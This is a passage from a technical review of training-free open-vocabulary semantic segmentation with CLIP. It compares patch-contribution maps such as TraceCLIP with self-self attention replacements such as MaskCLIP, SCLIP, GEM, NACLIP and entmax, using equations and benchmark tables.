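Raw attention is the most informative comparison. It shows where the class token attends, while the contributions also include what information it takes from each patch and how well that matches the text. This adds nearly 11 points of mIoU. The lead in average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is smaller, at 5.6 points over raw attention and 3.3 over Chefer's method, so some of the mIoU lead may come from a better-placed threshold.

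As with the reversed plain maps, a test with one labelled class per image can't show how closely the maps follow the wording. Gandelsman and colleagues offer some evidence by subtracting the map for one description from the map for another. They give examples in which the remaining areas match what only one description mentions, but they don't measure this over a dataset.

### TraceCLIP's probe of the contributions

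TraceCLIP, published by Liu and colleagues in July 2026, gives a more direct comparison with the plain map. It uses the same terms but keeps the layers separate, so each patch has one contribution vector per layer, summed over heads. Liu and colleagues ran these vectors and the final patch tokens through the same three COCO tests. "Right name" in the table is the share of boxes named correctly from the averaged vectors.

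| Vectors compared with the text | Right name, B/16 | Top patch in box, B/16 | Inside − outside, B/16 | Right name, L/14 | Top patch in box, L/14 | Inside − outside, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 | 8.7% | 14.0% | −0.048 |
| Values, last layer | 8.4% | 21.8% | 0.000 | 7.4% | 26.4% | 0.005 |
| Contributions, fourth-last layer | 7.9% | 38.4% | 0.021 | 35.8% | 60.8% | 0.188 |
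| Contributions, third-last layer | 25.5% | 60.9% | 0.132 | 32.9% | 60.9% | 0.180 |
| Contributions, second-last layer | 37.0% | 62.7% | 0.215 | 42.8% | 64.9% | 0.257 |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% | 0.275 | 47.1% | 68.9% | 0.287 |

The contributions aren't inverted in any of the four layers, and in the last layer their top patch falls inside the box more than three times as often as the top patch from the final patch tokens. The frozen encoder evidently has usable location information that the plain map doesn't show. But about a third of the contributions' top patches still lie outside the box, and more than half of the boxes get the wrong name.

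A contribution is a value multiplied by an attention weight, yet the values alone do about as badly as the final patch tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the class token's attention selects the patches that matter for the text. The explanation may be a little different if they compared patches with texts by cosine, as they did for whole boxes. Cosine ignores a vector's length, so with one head the attention weight would not affect a patch's score. With 12 heads, the weights change the direction of the summed vector, because heads in which the class token attends more to the patch contribute more to the sum. Part of the improvement would then come from giving more weight to the right heads at each patch.

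### Why good evidence doesn't make good regions

A map can peak on the dog and still outline it poorly. Liu and colleagues labelled every patch with the class that best matched its last-layer contribution. With ViT-B/16, this gave a mean mIoU of 25.6 over the five datasets without a background class, more than double the 11.9 from the final patch tokens but far below the 37 to 38 of good training-free methods. Contributions from the third-last layer gave 16.5, and those from the second-last gave 20.4.

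This method labels each patch independently. A patch of brown fur may fit "cow" as well as "dog", and the method does not compare it with neighbouring patches to decide between them. Patches that the class token hardly attends to had little influence on the score during training, so there is less reason to expect their contributions to match the right text.

Plain values do slightly better than contributions in this task, with a mean of 26.3, although they did far worse in the COCO probe. The paper doesn't discuss this difference. It may arise partly because, as the example above suggests, attention weights matter less for choosing between classes at a patch than for finding the best patch for a class. That doesn't explain why boxes so rarely got the right name with plain values.

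### The semantic-geodesic gate

TraceCLIP therefore uses the contributions to make a first guess at the labels, not as its final scores. It then uses this guess to choose which patches should share information. "Geodesic" refers to the shortest path between two patches across the image.

1. Compare each patch's last-layer contribution with all class names. The best class is the preliminary label $L_i$, and its softmax probability is the confidence $P_i$.

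2. Connect each patch to its neighbours above, below, left and right. A step between two patches with the same label costs 1. A step between patches with different labels costs more if both labels are confident:

$$w_{ij}=1+\beta\,m_{ij}\min(P_i,P_j)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 1 in all experiments.

3. Find the cheapest path between every pair of patches, and call its cost $D_{ij}$. Turn the cost into a gate that is high for close pairs and low for distant ones:

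$$G_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_r\exp(-D_{ir}^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

In this formula $\sigma$ sets how quickly the gate falls off with distance and has nothing to do with layer normalisation.

4. Compute attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ between patches in the last layer by comparing queries with queries, and multiply them by the gate. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new weights are

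$$\tilde A_{ij}^h=\frac{A_{ij}^h\,G_{ij}^{\lambda}}{\sum_r A_{ir}^h\,G_{ir}^{\lambda}},\qquad \lambda=1.5$$

5. Use these weights to average the last layer's values, apply the output projection, the final normalisation and $P$, and compare the result with the class names.

If a dog patch with confidence 0.9 is next to a lawn patch with confidence 0.6, the step between them has length 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, compared with 1 for a step to another dog patch. With $\sigma$ = 2, chosen only for illustration, the Gaussian is 0.73 for the lawn patch and 0.88 for the other dog patch. Raising both values to the power 1.5 makes the lawn patch count about a quarter less than the other dog patch, if their attention weights are equal.

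The penalty is mild because one crossing adds at most 1 to a path, no more than an extra step within the same region. Even if all preliminary labels were identical, the gate would still favour nearby patches over distant ones. That alone may help, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object.

Liu and colleagues measured the parts of the method separately, again as a mean over the five datasets without a background class. Averaging values with query-query weights scored 37.5, and averaging them with the gate alone scored 30.1. Combining the two scored 39.8, so adding the gate to the query-query weights gains 2.3 points. They didn't test a gate with $\beta$ = 0, which would keep the preference for nearby patches and drop the preliminary labels, so it's unclear how much of the 2.3 points comes from the contributions.

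### Results on eight test sets

The TraceCLIP paper includes SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP (the modified CLIP of Hajimiri and colleagues) in its comparison. All three are training-free methods that change the attention of the last layer. The table gives the mIoU with ViT-B/16.

| Test set | Unmodified CLIP | SCLIP | ClearCLIP | NACLIP | TraceCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, no background | 41.8 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
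| PASCAL Context, no background | 9.2 | 34.2 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| COCO-Stuff | 4.4 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Cityscapes | 5.5 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ADE20K | 2.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| **Mean of these five** | 12.6 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 39.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | 16.2 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| PASCAL Context | 7.7 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 34.7 |
| COCO-Object | 5.5 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
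| **Mean of these three** | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 41.4 | 42.7 |

TraceCLIP has the best score on seven of the eight test sets, though its lead on ADE20K is only 0.1 points. The exception is VOC with background, where SCLIP and NACLIP are marginally ahead. With ViT-L/14, TraceCLIP's means are 39.0 and 38.4, 4.5 and 2.9 points above ClearCLIP, the best earlier method listed for that encoder (NACLIP isn't listed). TraceCLIP's means are lower with the larger encoder than with the smaller one in both settings, although the larger encoder did better in the COCO probe.

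Liu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers but ran their own method on windows of 448 by 448 pixels, four times the area of Hajimiri and colleagues' windows. Differences of a point or two between methods could come from this difference in setup. The test of the separate parts is more reliable because it used one pipeline throughout. In that test, query-query weights without the gate scored 37.5, the same as the published mean for ClearCLIP, which uses the same kind of weights. The larger windows therefore don't seem to explain the 2.3-point gain from the gate, at least in comparison with ClearCLIP.

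Most of TraceCLIP's accuracy comes from averaging values over similar patches, which is the fix proposed by researchers who see the last layer's attention as the problem. The patch contributions add a correction to the result.

### ResNets and encoders other than CLIP

CLIP's ResNets apply a nonlinear function after every residual addition, so one can't write the whole network as a sum. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits only the last step, attention pooling, where the image vector is still a sum over heads and positions. It splits this sum further by neuron, meaning a channel of the last feature grid. Each neuron-head pair contributes along nearly one fixed direction in the joint space. Replacing every pair's contribution with its single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%.

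To segment an image, they pick the 20,000 neuron-head pairs whose directions best match the class name, multiply each neuron's activation map by the corresponding head's contribution map, and add up the products. On PASCAL Context this gives an mIoU of 26.2, compared with 22.8 for MaskCLIP in the same setup and 22.2 for self-self attention. The head maps alone reach 24.7 and the neuron maps alone 16.5. In one example the head maps have negative values on a dog for the word "dog", so contribution maps can also be inverted. All of these scores are well below the 40.1 they quote for a recent method with ViT-B/16.

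Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extend the idea to transformers that have no text encoder at all, such as DeiT (trained on ImageNet labels) and DINO. Their program works backwards from the image vector through the network's computation, splits every linear step into its terms, and stops at nonlinear ones. The resulting contributions don't lie in CLIP's joint space. To compare them with text, Balasubramanian and colleagues train a linear map $f_j$ for each component $j$ (a head or feed-forward block), with contribution $c_j$, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's image vector for the same picture:

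$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_j f_j(c_j),\,M_{\text{image}}(I)\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_j\lVert f_j^{\top}f_j-\mathbb{1}\rVert_F$$

The expectation is over images, $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ here weights the second term. That term keeps each map close to a rotation, so a feature that is strong in one component stays strong after mapping. Training requires images but no labels, though it fits new parameters, so the method isn't strictly training-free.

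In a test on outlining ImageNet classes, it reaches an mIoU of 52.9 with DeiT and 48.6 with DINO, compared with 47.9 and 45.4 for Chefer's method. Not all these networks concentrate their direct effects in the last layers. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one at a time, starting from the last, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon fell to zero. The networks trained on ImageNet lost all accuracy only after more than half their layers had been averaged out. In those networks, a map made from four late layers would leave out much more of the evidence.

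### Only direct effects count

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only direct effects and leave out the flow of information from early layers to deeper ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues state the same limit for their method. A feed-forward block may add almost nothing directly to the class token and still matter a great deal, by changing patch tokens that the class token attends to in later layers.

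In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues follow one such route. A neuron in a feed-forward block writes a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ into token $i$, multiplied by its activation $p_i^{l,n}$. Later attention layers carry part of this to the class token. Leaving out layer normalisation, the neuron's second-order effect is

$$\phi^{l,n}=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

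The formula splits the second-order effects by the neuron they come from. This adds nothing to the total, because the late contributions already include these effects. Averaging out the second-order effects of all neurons in one late layer of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, so the feed-forward blocks matter far more than their direct terms suggest.

Gandelsman and colleagues also make maps from the neurons. For each class name, they take the 200 neurons whose effects align most strongly with the text and average their activations at each patch. On ImageNet-Segmentation this gives an mIoU of 59.0, against 58.1 for the patch contributions (whose scores in this comparison are higher than in the original paper). The gain is small, but in the examples the neuron maps cover more of the object, while the contributions tend to highlight its most distinctive parts. The neuron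 analysis still treats the attention weights as given, so it leaves out how neurons change queries and keys, and therefore where the class token attends.

Direct contributions may also point to the wrong location. The index $i$ in $c_{i,l,h}$ is the position of a token as it enters block $l$, and by then the token has exchanged information with all the others. If information about the dog moved to a lawn patch in an early block and reached the class token from there in the last one, the map would highlight the lawn. Shi and colleagues' account of lazy aggregation predicts this kind of transfer. In the COCO probe, about two thirds of the top patches fall inside the right box, which suggests that such transfer doesn't dominate, but it could explain some of the misses.

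## Second view: the last layer's attention mixes regions, so it should be replaced

Direct contributions use only the row of each attention matrix in which the class token attends to the patches. A plain map also depends on the other rows, in which the patches collect values from one another. According to the second view, the problem is in these rows in the last layer, where query-key attention makes almost every patch attend to the same prominent places. A patch's output then represents those places instead of its own part of the image. The proposed remedies keep CLIP's learned matrices but compute the attention weights differently.

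### How mixing spoils a patch's score

Take an image with three patches, two on a dog and one on grass. Compared with the text "dog", their values score 0.30, 0.28 and −0.05. Attention adds up values with weights, so the score of its output is the same weighted sum of these three numbers (with a single head, and before the rest of the block). If the first dog patch gives the three patches weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, its score is

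$$0.1\times 0.30+0.1\times 0.28+0.8\times(-0.05)=0.018$$

With weights of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, the same values give

$$0.45\times 0.30+0.43\times 0.28+0.12\times(-0.05)=0.249$$

If all three patches use the first set of weights, they all score 0.018 and the map is flat. Uniform mixing therefore explains a flat map but not an inverted one, which would require the dog patches to attend to the grass and the grass patch to attend to the dog.

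*SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) mapped the last layer's attention from several points in an image. The maps often showed the outline of the main objects, but they looked much the same from every point. In one example, CLIP picked the right class names for a picture of a flamingo but put them in the wrong places, labelling the bird as water and the water and land as flamingo. These results come from only a few selected images.

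Li and colleagues measured the effect over whole datasets. In each image, they took the patch with the highest text score and computed what share of its last-layer attention fell on the named object. With query-key attention, this share passed the thresholds they tried in few images, and with their replacement it did in most. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the top patch in an inverted map usually lies on the background. If they chose the top patch separately for each version of the model, they mostly measured query-key attention from background patches.

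CLIP's training gives little reason to expect better, since the loss never depends on a patch's own query in the last block.

### One formula, and the option of no mixing

Leaving out the head index, the last attention layer computes

$$o_i=\sum_j S_{ij}\,W_{VO}\,\tilde z_j,\qquad S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Each remedy replaces $S_{ij}$. The remedies also differ in how much of the rest of the block (the residual addition and the feed-forward step) they keep, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

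MaskCLIP, from *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, has the simplest replacement. Every patch attends only to itself:

$$S_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & i=j\\ 0 & i\neq j\end{cases}\qquad\text{so}\qquad o_i=W_{VO}\,\tilde z_i$$

MaskCLIP removes the queries and keys from the last attention layer and keeps only the value path. The argument for this starts with CLIP's ResNets, where the image vector is a weighted sum of projected values. If that sum matches a caption, the projected values at individual places probably match parts of the caption. The same reasoning applies to the class token of a vision transformer, but there MaskCLIP also adds the block's input back to the result. According to *Grounding Everything* (Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues, 2023), MaskCLIP drops the last feed-forward block.

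Zhou, Loy and Dai, who proposed MaskCLIP, first started a segmentation network from CLIP's weights and fine-tuned it on masks for some of a dataset's classes. The network did well on those classes but failed on the others. They suspected that these changes had broken the link between image features and texts, so they left CLIP frozen. With ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP raised the mIoU from 9.0 to 21.7 on PASCAL Context without background and from 4.3 to 12.5 on COCO-Stuff. With ResNet-50, the Context score rose from 8.3 to 18.5.

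The drawback is that each patch gets its label without help from the others, so the labels are noisy. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an optional step called key smoothing, which averages the class scores of patches with similar keys:

$$s_i'(t)=\sum_j\cos(k_i,k_j)\,s_j(t)$$

This raises the Context score with ViT-B/16 to 23.9, but it can also fail badly. In one of the paper's examples, it labels the whole image "horse", probably because cosines fall off slowly. When two patches have a cosine of 0.5, each still adds half its scores to the other's, so the many patches of a large object can outweigh everything else in the picture. Later methods moved the averaging into the attention layer, where the softmax makes the weights fall off faster.

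### Values compared with values

In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues build the attention weights from the values themselves:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(s\;v_i\cdot v_j\right)$$

Here $s$ is the usual scale factor. They argue that queries and keys come from two different projections, so without training on local regions, a match between them may not mean that two patches show the same object. If the same projection is used for both the comparison and the output, a patch is most similar to itself, then to patches that look like it or lie nearby.

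They apply this in several layers, along a second path that runs beside the original network. The original tokens $z^{l}$ pass through the unmodified blocks. The second path, $y^{l}$, starts as a copy of them at depth $d$ and collects the outputs of the new attention:

$$y^{\,l}=y^{\,l-1}+a_{vv}^{\,l}\!\left(z^{\,l-1}\right)\quad\text{for } l\ge d,\qquad y^{\,d-1}=z^{\,d-1}$$

The new attention in each layer takes $z$, not $y$, as input, so every layer still gets the kind of input it had during training. The second path keeps the residual sum and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Li and colleagues set $d$ to 7, though mean score contrast on COCO varied by only 0.42 percentage points for depths from 1 to 10.

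Their ablation on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 explains the need for the second path. The numbers are mean score contrast in percent.

| Where value-value attention replaces query-key attention | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | −16.73 |
| Last layer only | 29.13 |
| Several layers, one path | −7.73 |
| Several layers, parallel path | 32.30 |

Changing only the last layer reverses the sign and produces nearly all of the gain. Changing several layers in a single path ruins the result, because each changed layer gives the next one input unlike what it was trained on. The parallel path avoids this problem but scores only about three points higher than changing the last layer alone.

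The last two gains may not come from attention alone. The ablation ends at 34.32, the same score the paper reports elsewhere for the full method, which includes a separate correction of the features. Without that correction, the modified architecture scores 31.15. The rows above probably include the correction too, but it adds only about three points, too few to account for a jump of 46.

The full method reaches an mIoU of 55.78 for outlining known concepts on VOC 2012, compared with 17.36 for the plain map and 37.36 for the reversed plain map. It works about as well on ResNet-50, where it raises the mIoU from 17.78 to 53.85 and the contrast from −27.88% to 44.60%. A CLIP ResNet has attention only in its final pooling layer, so this suggests that one attention step that mixes regions badly is enough to invert a map.

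CLIP Surgery scores 29.3 on Context, 21.9 on COCO-Stuff and 31.4 on Cityscapes when labelling every pixel. MaskCLIP scores 22.4, 15.3 and 22.7 in the same setup.

### Queries with queries, keys with keys

SCLIP changes only the last layer and leaves the values out of the comparison. It compares queries with queries, compares keys with keys, and adds the two sets of weights:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot q_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)+\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

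Wang and colleagues argue that a patch needs high attention to itself to keep its own location, and some attention to similar patches to get a smooth and reliable label. MaskCLIP provides only the attention to itself. Wang and colleagues describe no other change to the block, so the residual addition and the feed-forward step apparently stay in place. The weights in this formula add up to two instead of one, so if the residual addition stays, the attention result enters it at double strength. This may contribute to the improvement.

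The mean mIoU over the usual eight test sets rises from 14.1 to 38.2 with ViT-B/16. MaskCLIP's mean is 30.3 in their comparison.

They also tried simpler ways to make the attention more local. Sharpening the softmax by dividing its inputs by 2 instead of 8 raised the VOC score from 18.8 to 21.7, but lowered the scores on Context and COCO-Stuff. In the limit, where each patch attends only to its single best match, the VOC score fell to 14.8, evidently because sharpening can't help when the best match is in the wrong place.

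Restricting query-key attention to a window of 3 by 3 patches gave 42.9 on VOC, about the same as MaskCLIP's 43.4, and wider windows did worse. Reusing the third layer's attention map gave 43.0. All of these scores are far below SCLIP's 59.1.

### Normalised and repeated comparison

Bousselham and colleagues call their method GEM, for Grounding Everything Module. It extends CLIP Surgery's parallel path from values to all three projections. In plain self-self attention, tokens with long vectors can dominate the weights whether or not they are similar to anything. GEM therefore scales each projected token to length one, then lets the tokens average with each other before it computes the final weights. For a projection matrix $W$ (query, key or value), writing $x_i$ for a token:

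$$p_i^{0}=\frac{W x_i}{\lVert W x_i\rVert},\qquad p_i^{k}\propto\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{p_i^{k-1}\cdot p_j^{k-1}}{\tau}\right)p_j^{k-1},\qquad \lVert p_i^{k}\rVert=1$$

After $K$ rounds, the attention weights are

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{p_i^{K}\cdot p_j^{K}}{\tau}\right)$$

GEM applies these weights to the original values and combines the results for the three projections. The temperature $\tau$ is the square root of the token dimension divided by the average token length, so nobody has to tune it for each dataset. Like CLIP Surgery, GEM keeps the residual sum in its parallel path and leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

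With ViT-B/16 it scores 46.2 on VOC, 32.6 on Context without background and 15.7 on ADE20K. In the same evaluation, CLIP Surgery scores 41.2, 30.5 and 12.9, and MaskCLIP 28.6, 23.8 and 10.2. Bousselham and colleagues state that they fix $K$ at one, but their ablation gives 45.5 on VOC for one round and 46.2 for two. On Context, one round is best. The published VOC and Context scores therefore seem to use the better setting for each dataset, though the gain is less than a point.

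The gains also hold on a much larger vocabulary. OpenImages-V7 has nearly 6,000 classes and marks individual points instead of full outlines. For classes known to be in the image, GEM reaches an IoU of 50.9 over these points, compared with 47.8 for CLIP Surgery, 42.0 for MaskCLIP and 27.6 for unmodified CLIP. Some remaining errors are unrelated to attention. For "Human body", GEM marks both a person and the body of a car, which Bousselham and colleagues attribute to the text encoder.

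### A preference for neighbours

NACLIP by Hajimiri and colleagues compares keys with keys and adds a bonus for patches that are close together in the image:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}+\omega_{ij}\right),\qquad \omega_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distance is in patches and $\sigma$ is 5. Neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, but Hajimiri and colleagues found that SCLIP's attention could differ sharply between two neighbours on the same object. They use keys because they interpret a key as representing what a patch is, and a query as representing what to look for in other patches. Their last block outputs only the attention result, without the residual addition or the feed-forward step.

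NACLIP also objects that SCLIP's vectors aren't normalised, so a patch may not attend most to itself. Suppose a patch has a key of length 4, and a distant outlier has a key of length 10 at an angle of 60° to it. The patch's product with itself is 16, and its product with the outlier is 4 × 10 × 0.5 = 20. After division by 8, the scores are 2.0 for the patch and 2.5 for the outlier, so the patch attends more to the outlier. NACLIP adds 1 to the patch's own score and almost nothing to the outlier's. The scores become 3.0 and about 2.5, so the patch attends more to itself.

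But NACLIP doesn't normalise the keys either. If the outlier's key had length 14, its score would be 3.5 and still be the highest. GEM's normalisation removes this problem, while the neighbour bonus only reduces it.

NACLIP's mean over the eight test sets is 39.4, compared with SCLIP's 38.2.

### The same block with different weights

The published scores don't show which comparison works best, because they vary widely between papers even for the same comparison. Key-key attention alone, with ViT-B/16 on VOC with background, scores 58.4 in the SCLIP paper, 43.9 in the GEM paper (without normalisation) and 36.0 in the NACLIP paper. Something other than the attention weights must account for the 22-point gap between the SCLIP and NACLIP papers, which use the same image size and windows.

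*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) makes a fairer comparison by replacing only the attention weights in the last layer and keeping everything else, including the residual addition and the feed-forward block. The table gives the mIoU for ViT-B/16 on images whose shorter side is 448 pixels. The entmax columns use a substitute for the softmax, explained below.

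| Attention weights from | VOC, softmax | VOC, entmax | Context, softmax | Context, entmax | ADE20K, softmax | ADE20K, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 13.35 | 23.25 | 8.11 | 10.28 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Query-query | 33.21 | 42.58 | 21.77 | 27.77 | 5.69 | 12.90 |
| Key-key | 21.33 | 30.08 | 18.86 | 21.04 | 4.81 | 9.05 |
| Value-value | 45.27 | 42.52 | 28.43 | 27.02 | 13.20 | 12.72 |
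| Query-query and key-key, averaged | 27.68 | 38.07 | 21.36 | 25.85 | 5.28 | 11.82 |
| All three, averaged | 40.25 | 42.60 | 26.27 | 27.58 | 9.58 | 13.11 |

With the ordinary softmax, every form of self-self attention beats query-key attention on every dataset. Value-value is the best by a wide margin, and averaging it with query-query and key-key gives worse results. SCLIP's combination of query-query and key-key does worse than query-query alone.

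A value-only version in the style of MaskCLIP scores 35.53 on VOC, 23.36 on Context and 10.85 on ADE20K. It beats query-query and key-key attention with the ordinary softmax, so in this setup not mixing patches works better than mixing them according to queries or keys. Only value-value attention clearly improves on using each patch's own value.

In GEM's ablation, by contrast, value-value attention without normalisation scored 41.9 on VOC, slightly below query-query (43.8) and key-key (43.9). GEM works over several layers and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, so how much the choice of projection matters probably depends on the rest of the architecture. Only one of the two studies supports CLIP Surgery's explanation for using values, which is that comparison and output should share a projection.

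### Zero weight for irrelevant patches

The softmax gives every patch a weight above zero. A patch that scores 5 below the best match still gets $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the best match's weight. These small weights add up, because an image of 448 by 448 pixels has 784 patches. If 700 of them are irrelevant and each gets 0.7% of the top weight, their combined weight is almost five times that of the best match.

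Entmax is a family of functions that can set such weights to zero. The softmax itself is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all sets of non-negative weights $p$ that sum to one, it picks the one that maximises the weighted score plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight out:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)=\arg\max_{p}\Big[\sum_j p_j z_j-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big]$$

Entmax uses a different entropy with a parameter $\alpha$ between 1 and 2:

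$$\mathrm{entmax}_\alpha(z)=\arg\max_{p}\Big[\sum_j p_j z_j+\frac{1-\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\Big]$$

The solution has the form

$$p_j=\big[(\alpha-1)z_j-\theta\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\theta$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax approaches the softmax. Larger values set more weights to zero.

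With $\alpha=2$, scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while softmax would give weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Zohra and colleagues use the much milder $\alpha=1.2$. For this value, the formula implies that any patch scoring at least 5 below the best one gets a weight of exactly zero, since no weight can exceed one.

In the table, entmax raises the VOC score of query-query attention by 9.4 points and more than doubles its ADE20K score, but it lowers the scores of value-value attention on all three datasets. To explain the difference, Zohra and colleagues measured how much of a patch's attention lands on patches of other classes, and they report that the gain from entmax grows with this share. Value-value attention in ViT-B/16 already concentrates on the right object, so the threshold mostly removes useful patches. In the larger ViT-L/14, where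 attention is more diffuse, entmax improves even value-value attention.

The effect of image size is also consistent with this finding. On VOC, the gain from query-query attention grows from 6.7 points at 224 pixels to 9.4 at 448, where attention can spread over four times as many patches.

However, diffuse attention alone doesn't predict how much entmax helps. Query-key attention spreads over the whole image, yet entmax improves it by only 0.4 points on ADE20K, compared with 7.2 for query-query attention. Zohra and colleagues explain that query-key attention already groups patches badly. Entmax can remove its weak connections but keeps the strong ones, many of which link patches to the wrong region.

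They also tested whether sparsity alone explains the benefit. On VOC at 224 pixels, query-key attention scores 13.44. Setting the same number of weights to zero at random gives 13.38, so it matters which connections are removed. Entmax scores 21.75, and halving the softmax temperature scores 19.41, which is about 70% of entmax's gain. They report only one temperature, so a better one might narrow the gap further. Halving the temperature achieves 80% of the gain on Context but slightly lowers the score on ADE20K.

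In a second task, the model must pick the right caption for a box from eleven candidates, where the wrong ones differ in a single attribute such as colour or material. Entmax raises accuracy from 9.96% to 17.50% with query-query attention, and from 18.43% to 19.69% with value-value attention. Guessing would give about 9%, so most of these scores are low. Query-key attention gets 4.44%, well below chance, and entmax doesn't help.

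### Does self-self attention only smooth the map?

All the remedies average each patch with similar patches, and this kind of averaging improves almost any noisy map. The improvement might therefore come from smoothing rather than from better use of the information CLIP encodes about the image.

The algebra supports this. Consider one head, and leave out the residual addition, the feed-forward block and the final normalisation. Because the remaining steps are linear,

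$$\Big\langle P\sum_j S_{ij}W_{VO}\tilde z_j,\;M_{\text{text}}(t)\Big\rangle=\sum_j S_{ij}\,\Big\langle P\,W_{VO}\tilde z_j,\;M_{\text{text}}(t)\Big\rangle$$

The inner product on the right is the score MaskCLIP gives patch $j$. A self-self attention map is therefore a MaskCLIP map in which each patch's score is replaced by an average over similar patches, much like key smoothing with softmax weights. The full model works the same way, except that each head smooths its own part of the score.

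Bousselham and colleagues describe self-self attention as a kind of clustering. When they applied it repeatedly to 20 random vectors, the vectors gathered into groups, which became fewer and larger with higher temperatures and more rounds. Random vectors have no meaning, so the grouping comes from the operation itself.

SCLIP's own ablation further supports the objection. Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP's query and key matrices with a single random matrix and compared the projected tokens with each other. The score fell only from 59.1 to 57.1 on VOC, from 34.2 to 32.4 on Context and from 22.4 to 20.6 on COCO-Stuff. Comparing the tokens without any projection gave 57.5 on VOC. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the learned queries and keys add at most about two points, and that nearly all of the score comes from the tokens' similarity to each other. Training a projection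 on 64 labelled images per dataset raised the VOC score to only 60.4.

Hajimiri and colleagues also tried attention weights that ignore the image. With only the neighbour bonus in the softmax and the rest of the block unchanged, the mean over the eight test sets was 25.9. Key-key attention alone gave 25.4, the two together gave 27.9, and CLIP's original attention gave 13.6. This looks like strong evidence that plain local averaging is enough.

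The bonus is at most 1, so a patch gives itself only $e$ ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as it gives the most distant patch. In a 14 by 14 grid, a central patch puts less than 1% of its weight on itself, and its attention result is close to an average over the entire window. Such an average contains little local information, so a more likely explanation for the higher score is that the misleading query-key result is gone and the residual stream still carries each patch's own content.

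One reply to the objection is therefore that most of the improvement doesn't come from smoothing. We can roughly estimate how much does from the like-for-like scores of Zohra and colleagues, if their value-only version keeps the same parts of the block as the other versions.

| Step | VOC | Context | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| From query-key attention to values only | +22.2 | +15.3 | +9.1 |
| From values only to value-value attention | +9.7 | +5.1 | +2.4 |

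The first step provides 70 to 80% of the total gain without any averaging between patches. In SCLIP's means, MaskCLIP similarly accounts for 16.2 of the 24.1 points between unmodified CLIP and SCLIP. The values already contained the location, but query-key attention obscured it. Smoothing accounts for the rest of the gain.

A second reply is that smoothing helps only if it joins the right patches, which depends on how the similarity weights are computed. Zohra and colleagues report that self-self attention scores between 21.33 and 45.27 on VOC depending on the projection, so some similarity measures work much worse than others. This conflicts with SCLIP's finding that even a random projection works. The two studies differ in image size and windows, and possibly in how heavily they weight the attention output relative to the residual stream, so neither settles how much the choice of projection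 matters.

Bousselham and colleagues add that GEM makes object patches more similar to the matching text, relative to background patches, and not just more similar to each other. But smoothing alone could produce this improvement. If the values on an object are noisy versions of a vector that matches the text, their average will match the text better than most of them do individually.

The objection therefore applies to self-self attention's gain over MaskCLIP, but not to its larger gain over unmodified CLIP. Smoothing is not a problem for anyone who needs masks, but it means that a clean outline in such a map may reflect which patches look alike more than how well each patch fits the word.

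### What the replacement loses

Other researchers accept that query-key attention fails in the last layer but think the replacements discard too much. Wang, Yan and Kang (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, argue that patches need some context from the whole image, and that restricting attention to similar or nearby patches removes most of it. Their method, GCLIP, combines query-query attention in the last block with attention from the earlier blocks where image-wide patterns first appear.

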